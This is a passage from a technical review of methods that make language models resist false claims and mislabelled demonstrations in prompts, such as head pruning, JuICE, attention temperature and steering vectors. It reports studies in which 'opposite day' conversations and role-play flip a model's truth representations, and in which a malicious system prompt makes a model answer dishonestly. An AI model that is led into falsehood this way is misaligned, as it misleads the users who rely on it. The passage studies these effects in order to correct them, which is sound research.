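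Jin and colleagues used only questions that each model answered correctly without the false statement. On questions about capitals, PH3 raised the share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. GPT-J's share rose from 37.5% to 93.3%. When another language model had rewritten the false statement as a short document, GPT-J's gain was smaller, from 43.1% to 76.5%. Removing the heads that promote answers from memory instead raised the share of answers based on the context, from 50.3% to 88.8%. They acknowledge that they did not explore how removing heads affects the models' other abilities.

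A weakness of the scoring procedure is that it tests one head at a time while holding the outputs of the others fixed, so it misses any effect the change would have on later heads. The actual intervention removes several heads at once and lets the outputs of the remaining heads change.

### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, argue that one cannot sort heads permanently into the two groups. They compared prompts containing only a question, a question after one false sentence, and a question after a coherent paragraph built around the false claim. The paragraph for France, for example, describes Beijing as a centre of politics and the arts that "perfectly encapsulates the spirit of France".

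In tests on capitals with Gemma-2b, they removed one head at a time and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence.

| Head removed | False answer, after a sentence | False answer, after a paragraph | True answer, after a sentence | True answer, after a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
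| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Removing the last two heads makes the false answer more likely after a sentence but less likely after a paragraph. Someone who chose heads by testing them on single sentences would therefore get two of these four wrong for paragraphs. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", which is confusing because Jin and colleagues would call a head a memory head if removing it makes the false answer more likely.

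Whole attention blocks showed the same pattern. Removing almost any block lowered the true answer's probability when the prompt was a plain question, but raised it when the prompt included a false paragraph before the question. Only 6 of the 26 blocks raised it on all three kinds of prompt when removed.

The wording of the false claim also changes how strongly it affects the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that all 31 of their models were more likely to give the false answer after a paragraph making the claim than after a single sentence. But not every long text has this effect. LLaMA-2-7B gave the true capital 95.5% of the time after Jin and colleagues' document-style prompts, and never after Li and colleagues' paragraphs.

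Removing several helpful heads together causes a further problem. Li and colleagues ranked Gemma-2b's heads by how much each one's removal raised the true answer's probability after a false paragraph, and then removed the best ones together:

| Heads removed | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Best 1 | 0.12 |
| Best 3 | 0.24 |
| Best 10 | 0.14 |

Removing any one of the ten heads helped, but removing all ten worked worse than removing three. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order of the layers. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, and a later head that was promoting the false answer may start to promote the true one, in which case removing it does harm.

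### JuICE, or running the model twice

Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), deals with heads that change roles by using only heads that help on all three kinds of prompt. It scales each head's output up and down by several factors and adds up the changes in the true answer's probability, separately for each kind of prompt. It drops any head with a negative total on any of the three, then keeps the five or ten with the highest combined totals, depending on the model's size. It makes one such list of heads to strengthen and another of heads to weaken. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only four examples, all about capitals.

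To deal with later heads reacting to earlier changes, JuICE runs every prompt twice. The first run is normal and saves the outputs of the selected heads. The second run adds a scaled copy of each saved output to whatever the head now produces:

$$o_h \leftarrow o_h^{(2)} + \beta\, o_h^{(1)}$$

Here $o_h^{(1)}$ is head $h$'s output in the first run and $o_h^{(2)}$ is its output in the second. The factor $\beta$ is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. Li and colleagues also tested a single-run version that multiplies the head's current output by $1 + \beta$.

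With $\beta = -1$, the single run sets the selected heads to zero. JuICE also sets the earliest selected head to zero, because nothing before it has changed and its two outputs are identical. The methods differ from the next selected head onwards. Suppose an early head A and a late head B each push 2 logits towards the false answer, and the rest of the model pushes 0.5 logits the same way. Without A, head B pushes 1 logit towards the true answer instead. Negative numbers in the table favour the true answer.

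| Change | Head A | Head B | Rest of the model | Lead of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Zero A | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| JuICE on A and B | 2 − 2 = 0 | −1 − 2 = −3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Zeroing both heads brings back the wrong answer, because it removes the contribution that B makes towards the true answer once A is gone. JuICE keeps that contribution and also subtracts B's original one. The result, −3, is further towards the true answer than B's contribution alone, so the method can move activations outside their usual range.

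Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a small artificial transformer with two layers and one head in each. Together, the two heads work as an induction head, but the second can also recall a fact about the subject. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the second head's attention scores for the word to be copied and for the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ are the strengths with which it writes the two answers, the model gives the fact when

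$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and copies otherwise. The same head does both jobs, so neither label fits it. If copying dominates, both heads look like context heads, and removing both also removes the model's only way to recall the fact. JuICE recovers it. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but a real model has hundreds of heads that can interact in other ways.

### How much JuICE recovers

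The main test covers six kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for three of the six models.

| Model | Method | No false claim | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2b | PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2b | Single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
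| Gemma-2b | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Single run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| Phi-2 | None | 62.4 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Phi-2 | PH3 | 62.5 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Phi-2 | Single run | 62.0 | 44.7 | 43.7 |
| Phi-2 | JuICE | 62.5 | 53.4 | 50.2 |

After a false paragraph, Gemma-2b's accuracy recovers from almost zero to nearly what it is without the paragraph, while an instruction to ignore the passage raises it only to 10.5%. But PH3 also lowers Gemma-2b's accuracy by 17 points when the prompt contains no false claim, largely because accuracy on questions about authors falls from 73.0% to 33.3%. JuICE causes no comparable drop on these questions.

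The second run explains only part of JuICE's lead over PH3. After false paragraphs, it adds about 21 points to the single-run version in Gemma-2b, 11 in Llama-3-8B and 6.5 in Phi-2. In Llama-3-8B, the single-run version is already 34 points ahead of PH3. That lead must come from the choice of heads and from JuICE's ability to strengthen heads as well as remove them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PH3, which Jin and colleagues designed around single false sentences. However, PH3 had 200 examples for finding heads, while JuICE had four.

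Some of the gains have little to do with false claims. JuICE raises Llama-3-8B's accuracy on authors from 55.6% to 86.5% even when the prompt contains no false claim. Rescaling a few heads can't add facts to the model, so it probably already stored the correct authors but began its answers with other words. JuICE also has clear failures. With it, Phi-2 reaches only 2.1% accuracy after false paragraphs about company headquarters, compared with 36.2% for the unmodified model on the plain questions.

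With reworded prompts, JuICE's accuracy after a false paragraph was 70.5% for Gemma-2b and 70.7% for Llama-3-8B, so most of the gain remained. But the unmodified models can be very sensitive to wording. Fouilhé and colleagues found that after a false sentence, Qwen3-14B never preferred the true capital when the question came in a "Q: … A:" format, but preferred it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the same words about another country. Changing the end of the prompt can therefore affect the answers as much as the best intervention on heads, and a low score before an intervention may partly reflect the format of the question.

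The second run roughly doubles the computation for each prompt, and the model has to store outputs between runs. Li and colleagues expect only a slight loss of speed, but they say JuICE may not suit uses where efficiency matters most. PH3 adds no overhead once the heads are chosen.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) applied JuICE to a different conflict, between two contradictory facts that a model had learned in training. On invented biographies, it reports success rates from 84% in Qwen3-4B to 99% in OPT-2.7B. Neither that study nor the tests by Li and colleagues used demonstrations with wrong labels. It would be easy to adapt JuICE's selection rule to require that heads help after correct, permuted and random labels. But few heads might qualify, because the rule would exclude any head that copies labels, right or wrong.

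### Attention temperature

Other methods leave the heads' outputs alone and change how much attention each token gets. The simplest is a single number that applies to the whole model. A head computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights:

$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{scores}}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the vectors that the head compares, and $\tau$ is the attention temperature, normally 1. A higher $\tau$ spreads attention more evenly. It is separate from the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. If three demonstrations have scores of 3, 1 and 1 after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With $\tau = 2$, the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so if only the first demonstration is wrong, it has less influence.

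Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, worked out the best value for a simplified transformer that learns a linear relation from examples. Its average squared error has the form $a/\tau^2 - b/\tau + c$, where the constants depend on the model and the data, so the error is lowest at $\tau = 2a/b$. In a simple case, the best temperature is proportional to

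$$v + \frac{1}{l}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{w} + v d\right)$$

where $v$ is the variance of the inputs, $d$ their dimension, $w$ the variance of the coefficients to be learned, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the answers, and $l$ the length of the prompt, counted in examples including the question. Noisier answers call for a higher temperature, but the effect shrinks as the number of examples grows, since random errors then average out.

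Demir and Doğan also tried this on Llama-2-7B with SciQ, a set of science questions that each come with a supporting passage. Some examples in the prompt had wrong but related answers, such as "tissues" instead of "cells" for the smallest unit of an organ. One experiment varied the number of examples while keeping 60% of the answers wrong, and another varied the share of wrong answers among six examples. A well-chosen temperature improved exact-match scores in both. The best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers, as the theory predicts. They plot these gains but don't give the numbers, and they call their rule for choosing the temperature in real models preliminary.

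The theory assumes that errors are random and average to zero. Permuted labels are wrong in a consistent way, so they don't cancel out as examples accumulate. A very high temperature would still weaken a false induction head, because the head could no longer single out the labels of similar examples. If all labels were equally common, it would promote each about equally. But the head would also lose this ability when the labels are right, and every other head would become less selective too.

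### Blocking single tokens in worked solutions

Attention interventions can also target parts of a demonstration. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts with worked solutions to reasoning problems. The solutions were correct, but the model sometimes used details from them in its answer. In one case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used the fact that a jar holds 160 quarters, which came from the example and was irrelevant to the question.

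They noticed that such tokens tend to influence the output before they have taken in much information from their surroundings. Their method, few-shot attention intervention, looks for tokens like this in every layer. It averages over all heads how much attention each demonstration token pays to itself, and compares the result with a threshold:

$$\bar{A}_\ell(t_i, t_i) > \frac{\lambda}{i}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position in its demonstration, and $\lambda$ was 1 in the main tests. If the twentieth token spread its attention evenly over itself and the nineteen tokens before it, each would get about 0.05, so the method treats it as isolated if it gives itself 0.12. The method then zeroes the output token's attention to the isolated token in every head of the layer. The isolated token stays in the prompt, and the other demonstration tokens can still attend to it.

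The table gives accuracy in per cent with four worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 40.94 → 46.85 | 66.14 → 66.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.32 → 71.24 | 91.28 → 91.28 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 71.17 → 74.28 | 77.31 → 78.62 |
| Date understanding | 64.00 → 65.60 | 87.60 → 88.00 |
| Sports understanding | 95.60 → 96.00 | 97.20 → 98.00 |
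| Joining last letters | 58.67 → 62.00 | 84.00 → 85.33 |

No score fell, but most gains were small, especially in the larger model. The largest gain, on AQuA, was 15 of 254 questions. Three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters gained 1.5 to 1.8 points on GSM8K, averaged over eight ways of choosing the examples. These averages are more reliable evidence of a modest benefit.

Yan and colleagues also compared the selective method with blocking all attention from the output to the demonstrations. They used two sets of GSM8K problems: 146 that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved with every one of 45 different examples, and 347 that it solved with more than 90% of them, each paired with an example that had made the model fail. Blocking all attention reduced the failures in the second set but substantially lowered accuracy in the first, and the model more often answered without reasoning first. The selective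 method, which blocked about 16% of the demonstration tokens, also reduced the failures and did almost no harm to the first set. The result on the first set is more informative than the improvement on the second, which is weak evidence by itself. The model solves the problems in the second set with nearly any other example, so almost any small disturbance might have restored the right answer.

This method may not stop a model from copying wrong labels. A false induction head can connect a new review with the labels of similar reviews only if each label's position contains information about its review. Because that information comes from the label's surroundings, the rule might not treat the label as isolated. Yan and colleagues did not test the method on wrong labels.

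### Suppressing attention to a false claim

Someone who knows which words in the prompt are false can reduce the model's attention to them directly. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, did this by adding a negative number $\alpha$ to the attention score from each answer token to each token of the false claim, in every head and layer. This multiplies the claim's weight by $e^\alpha$ before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to one. With $\alpha = -2$, a claim's share of a head's attention falls from 2% to about 0.3%.

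In their main task, a user states a belief, as in "I believe that X", and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false. This is nearly the reverse of copying an error, since the model's own knowledge overrides the prompt.

Suppression clearly helped one of ten open models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4% overall, and from 59% to 71% on false claims. Llama-3.2-3B lost 2.4 points, and the other eight changed by about a point or less. Nguyen and Salim chose the best of four suppression strengths for each model using separate questions, so a poorly chosen strength probably doesn't explain all of these results.

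A second task, in which the model must say whether the claim is true, is closer to resisting false information. Suppression didn't help there either, since a model can't judge a claim well if it can hardly attend to it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on false claims fell from 83% to 80%, and Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on all claims fell from 60.9% to 56.0%.

The method also acts only on the answer's tokens. By then, other tokens in the prompt have already attended to the claim, so the answer can still pick up the claim's content from them. Weakening only the answer's attention to wrong labels in demonstrations would have the same problem, because the final "Answer:" and the words before it could already carry what the labels imply.

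## Steering activations toward truthful answers

Researchers compute a steering vector in advance from other texts, whereas JuICE reuses outputs from the same prompt. If a direction in a model's activations represents truth, shifting the activations along it might restore the right answer after false demonstrations, without researchers having to find the attention heads that copy wrong labels.

### Inference-time intervention

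The best-known method of this kind comes from a group at Harvard University. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, found that a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA with an accuracy about 40 points higher than that of the model's own answers. The comparison flatters the probe, which only has to choose between true and false, but it suggested that the model had information it was not using. To exploit this, they

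1. joined each TruthfulQA question to each of its true and false answers, ran the model on the resulting 5,918 texts, and saved every attention head's output at the last token;
2. trained a linear probe on each head to separate true from false answers, using four fifths of the texts, and measured its accuracy on the rest;
3. ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the best 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024;
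4. took, for each of these heads, the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones;
5. pushed each head's output along its direction at every token while the model wrote an answer.

The best head's probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many others did no better than guessing. The last step replaces the output $o_h$ of head $h$ as follows:

$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

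Here $\theta_h$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, and averages (0.8, 0.9) on true answers and (0.2, 0.1) on false ones. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length one. Along this direction, the true average lies at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.2 and the false average at 0.2. If the standard deviation along it is 1 and $\alpha$ is 2, the method adds 2 × 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to each output. An output of (0.5, −0.5) becomes (1.7, 1.1), and its position along the direction moves from −0.1, below the false average, to 1.9, above the true one. The researchers chose $\alpha = 15$, which moves the chosen heads' outputs far outside their usual range along these directions.

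They also tried using each probe's own weights as the direction, but this worked less well than the difference between averages. A random direction had almost no effect.

The term $\alpha\sigma_h\theta_h$ does not depend on the prompt, so the method adds the same vector to a layer's output every time. Storing this vector in the model's bias terms avoids any extra computation. But the method also makes the same change to the layer's output whether the demonstrations are right, wrong or absent.

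### What it achieved on TruthfulQA

Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each written answer was true and whether it was informative. The first column of figures shows the product of the two rates, so that a model cannot score highly by always replying "I have no comment". All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | True × informative | True | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
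| LLaMA-7B, intervention | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, demonstrations | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, demonstrations and intervention | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca, intervention | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna, intervention | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 |

The method became famous for doubling the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Part of such a gain can come from the model answering more cautiously. In Vicuna, the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84% (the first column divided by the second). *IDEEA* (2026) lists "refusal collapse" among the failures of inference-time intervention. Its own steering method picks a direction to suit each input's activations.

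The LLaMA-7B rows are more informative about correcting copied labels. MC1, the column closest to classification accuracy, hardly changed. Good demonstrations alone did better than the intervention alone. Adding the intervention to them raised the score on written answers by 1.9 points but did not improve MC1.

Later work found moderate gains on this measure. In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) repeated the method on LLaMA-2-7B with demonstrations in the prompt. MC1 rose from 33.5% to 36.4%, but accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell by about a point. Their version, which uses non-linear probes and averages over several tokens, reached 50.2% on TruthfulQA and gained 3 points on ARC. *LinEAS* (2025) reports gains of almost 5 points in MC1 for two other steering methods given 1,024 examples to learn from.

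All of this concerns errors that models learned in training. *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls them imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because people often wrote them in its training text. *TruthfulQA* also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the largest models answered these versions well. When the labels in a prompt are permuted, the error comes from the prompt and the model may have learned nothing false about film reviews, so there is no obvious reason for a direction that separates science from superstition to also separate "Positive" from "Negative".

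Evidence is mixed on how well the direction transfers to other datasets. Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA vectors to three other question sets without further tuning and gained 1.5 to 4.7 points. But *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA performed close to chance, on average, across eight other datasets. A vector might still help where its probe fails, because it could push the model towards more careful answers even if the probe cannot classify them.

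### A fixed vector and swapped labels

Permuted labels pose a problem for any fixed vector, because different questions need opposite corrections. Suppose the demonstrations leave "Positive" 0.8 logits behind "Negative" on a favourable review and 0.8 logits ahead on a hostile one. Both answers are wrong. A vector added just before the output step changes the difference between the two logits by roughly the same amount on every review:

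| Change in the lead of "Positive" | Favourable review | Hostile review |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 (wrong) | +0.8 (wrong) |
| +1 | +0.2 (right) | +1.8 (wrong) |
| −1 | −1.8 (wrong) | −0.2 (right) |

No single value corrects both reviews. To correct both, a vector has to act earlier in the model, where later layers can turn the same vector into different changes for different inputs. It might, for instance, make label-copying heads less active. Inference-time intervention acts on heads in many layers, so it could work this way, but a good result on TruthfulQA is not evidence that it does.

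Steering can more easily correct errors that all favour the same label. If every demonstration is labelled "cat", a constant shift towards "dog" can correct many answers. This is much the same as calibration, and too strong a shift would make the model label cats as "dog".

One can also build the vector from misleading prompts instead of true and false statements. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes this for prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question $q$, the method compares the residual stream at the last token of the prompt with and without the suggestion, and averages the differences:

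$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\left(h_\ell^{\text{misled}}(q) - h_\ell^{\text{plain}}(q)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $N$ is the number of questions. The method then tests adding positive and negative multiples of $v_\ell$ at different layers on a separate set of questions, and keeps the multiple and layer that most increase the right answer's lead over the suggested one. It adds the vector once, before the model begins its answer.

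Someone could replace the suggestion with false demonstrations. With two swapped labels, however, the parts of the difference that favour "Positive" and "Negative" would tend to cancel in the average, leaving only the changes that false demonstrations cause on every question. Those changes could be useful if the model has something like a general tendency to follow the demonstrations.

### Probes that respond to earlier statements

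A truth direction also has to keep representing truth when the prompt contains falsehoods. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how much earlier statements change the outputs of truth probes, using Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning.

One of their datasets consists of school science questions. A prompt might start with a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, then give the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. It labels each premise correct or incorrect and ends with a verdict on a possible answer, such as June. The probe reads the activations at that verdict.

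Some of the probes were trained on prompts without premises and then tested on prompts with them. In Llama-2-7B, one such probe rated answers that follow from the premises as true with an average probability of 0.78 when the prompt called the premises correct and 0.59 when it called them incorrect. For answers that contradict the premises, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41. The probability the probe assigns to the same answer therefore depends on what the prompt asserts.

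Irrelevant text also changed the probe's reading. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the same probe's reading changed 1.04 times as much, on average, as it did with the real premises. Unrelated facts changed it 0.90 times as much. Training a probe on prompts that included premises reduced this effect but did not eliminate it, lowering both ratios to about half.

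A statement can be true in the world or true given what the prompt asserts, and steering towards the second kind of truth could strengthen an error in the prompt. If a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome, for example, "Rome" may lie further than "Paris" along a direction that measures truth given the prompt. Something similar could happen with permuted labels, since calling a hostile review "Positive" is correct given how the demonstrations use the label. The probes seem to respond to both kinds of truth, so one cannot tell in advance which way steering along their direction would move the answer.

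Instruction tuning may make this worse. In the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B, the reading depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct. Schouten and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

They also moved the activations of premises labelled correct in the prompt towards "false", in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. This lowered the probability of answers that followed from those premises by up to about ten percentage points, as measured by the same probe. Wrong demonstrations could perhaps be moved towards "false" in the same way, but anyone who knew which ones were wrong could simply delete them.

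### Directions that change with the instruction, task or conversation

Even a simple question in front of a statement can change the direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions for simple facts were almost at right angles. If $\phi$ is the angle between the old direction and the new one, a push of size $s$ along the old direction moves the activations by

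$$s \cos\phi$$

along the new one. At 60 degrees, half the push is useful. At 90 degrees none is, and beyond that the push goes the wrong way.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes but did not steer the model, so the old vector may still affect its answers. Directions learned under differently worded instructions were very similar to each other. Computing the vector from prompts in the same format as those being corrected might therefore avoid much of the problem.

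The probes did worse when the task changed. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on positive statements had an AUROC near zero on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which means it ranked false statements above true ones. It ranked them correctly only from the middle layers on. A probe trained on counting matches among two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A direction learned from simple facts would probably be of little use in Operator Induction.

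A few false answers in a conversation can reverse a truth direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and then inserted two false answers as if the model had given them, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. The model's accuracy on basic science questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. False answers now scored as more factual than true ones along a direction learned without this conversation.

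The instruction makes this different from ordinary false demonstrations. The gap between true and false answers had already shrunk sharply before the first false answer, and the false answers then reversed its sign.

Lampinen and colleagues made the direction withstand this prompt by including opposite-day conversations in the probe's training data. But other conversations still reversed it for the topics they covered. Gemma answered 77.8% of questions about chakras correctly before a role-play about their spiritual power and none afterward, and its factuality readings for those questions reversed. It still got 95% of general science questions right. In separate steering experiments, the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The representations changed less in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and hardly at all in one with 4 billion, so tests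 on small models could miss the problem.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report contrasting results in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, using either a description or up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life. The model's statements changed, but truth probes still mostly placed false beliefs of the period, such as the existence of a luminiferous aether, close to other falsehoods. However, the examples in these prompts were biographical facts, so they did not teach the model to answer the later questions falsely.

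### Steering that does nothing or backfires

Steering can improve answers on average while making many individual answers worse. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested a common method called contrastive activation addition on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The method takes the average activation for answers that show some behaviour, subtracts the average for answers that lack it, and adds the difference, called a steering vector, to the residual stream. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes, with 250 examples to compute each vector and 500 to test it.

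The vectors moved the model in the intended direction on average, but in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Braun and colleagues counted any drop in the desired option's lead over the other option as a move in the wrong direction, so these moves did not always change the model's answer.

They also computed vectors in seven ways, some with five demonstrations in the prompt, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, and still perform about equally well. This is another reason for caution about the angles that Poulis and colleagues measured.

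Reliability depended more on the behaviour itself. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in a similar direction, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the vector. One can measure both before steering. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes the failures to behaviours that no single straight direction represents well. Truth on TruthfulQA is not an ideal target by this standard, since Li and colleagues found heavy overlap between the activations for true and false answers even in their best attention head.

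*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, October 2026) gives the clearest example of a direction that researchers can read but not use for steering. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which it must combine up to six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94.

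The researchers then steered with probe weights, with differences between averages, and with vectors that they had directly optimised to make right answers more likely. In their tests on attention heads, each with 256 new problems, steering never corrected more than 5 answers:

| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimised | 5 | 3 |
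| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The model was small and trained on one puzzle, so these results are weak evidence of how larger models would respond. But that simplicity allowed an unusually thorough search for a useful direction, and no dependable gain turned up across many layers, components, positions and strengths.

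### The closest tests to false demonstrations

No known published experiment has steered a model along a truth direction after false demonstrations and counted the corrected answers, so there is no figure to compare with the ten points that GPT-J gained from early exit.

The closest test used probes without steering. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain factual statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on MMLU exam questions. Each prompt contained no demonstrations, five correct ones, or two correct ones followed by three wrong ones, and ended with a question and either its right answer or a wrong one. The probes separated right from wrong answers almost equally well whether the demonstrations were all correct or mostly wrong.

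That result is encouraging, but Bao and colleagues' probe reads layer 12 of 32. They note the similarity to Halawi and colleagues' finding that early layers are insensitive to false demonstrations. The same probe might do worse in later layers, where the wrong labels have more influence. Three unrelated wrong answers are also a weaker test than a long list of permuted labels.

If the probe does stay accurate after wrong demonstrations, one could skip steering, attach each permitted label to the question, and choose the label that the probe rates most likely to be true. This avoids the problem of the fixed vector, because the probe scores each review separately. Bao and colleagues did something similar with trivia questions after ordinary demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers were right 55.3% of the time overall, and the 80% of them that the probe accepted were right 64.1% of the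 time. The researchers did not test this after wrong demonstrations.

The most favourable evidence for steering concerns instructions to behave badly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a single honesty direction corrected dishonesty in four settings, including one where a malicious system prompt caused it, while the text stayed coherent. The paper attributes weaker results elsewhere largely to poor training data for the vector and a poor choice of layer. An instruction to deceive may produce a clearer difference inside the model between honest and dishonest answers than a list of mislabelled reviews, which contains no such instruction.

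False premises are closer to false demonstrations in this respect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that Minerva-7B wrongly answered 29 of 125 prompts containing falsehoods. Most of these errors occurred when the question took the falsehood for granted, such as by asking how many people live in "London, capital of France". In 25 of the 29 cases, the true answer was among the ten most probable tokens in at least one of the model's later layers. It ranked first in only 5, so steering towards truth would usually have to raise the right answer above several others.

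## What is lost when the examples should be followed

The methods described so far make a model depend less on its prompt, but the prompt may not reveal whether its labels are mistakes. One person might label hostile reviews "Positive" by accident, and another might do it because they want the two words to swap meanings. If the prompts are identical, the model assigns the same probabilities in both cases. Let $p_{\text{true}}$ be the probability of the ordinary label and $p_{\text{rule}}$ the probability of the label that the examples imply. When the two labels differ,

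$$p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{rule}} \le 1$$

If the model answers only "Positive" or "Negative", the two people's chances of getting a right answer add up to exactly 1, so a repair that raises the first person's chance lowers the second's by the same amount.

Few people would swap "Positive" and "Negative" on purpose, but a company might tag a support message "urgent" only if a whole service is down. A furious message about a lost password would then be tagged "not urgent". Examples labelled by this rule are correct, but they conflict with the ordinary meaning of "urgent", just as mislabelled examples do.

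### Four cases

What a model loses by ignoring its examples depends on whether it could have answered without them.

| | The examples should be followed | The examples contain errors |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer zero-shot | Film reviews with correct labels. Ignoring the examples costs little. | Film reviews with labels permuted by mistake. Ignoring the examples restores the right answer. |
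| The model cannot answer zero-shot | The company's "urgent" tag, or classes called A and B. Ignoring the examples loses the rule. | Sums with an unknown operator, one of them wrong. Ignoring the examples loses the good ones too. |

Most of the evidence that repairs do little harm comes from the top left cell. The small losses that Halawi and colleagues measured after correct demonstrations are averages over ordinary classification datasets, and JuICE's accuracy without a false claim is for facts that the models can mostly recall. A model could do fairly well on many of these questions while ignoring every example.

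Krishna Kumar's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give an idea of how well the model can answer without demonstrations. The last column of the table takes the answers it got right after eight correct demonstrations and shows the share it had also given zero-shot.

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | After eight correct demonstrations | Correct answers also given zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 93% |
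| ETHOS (hate speech) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 88% |
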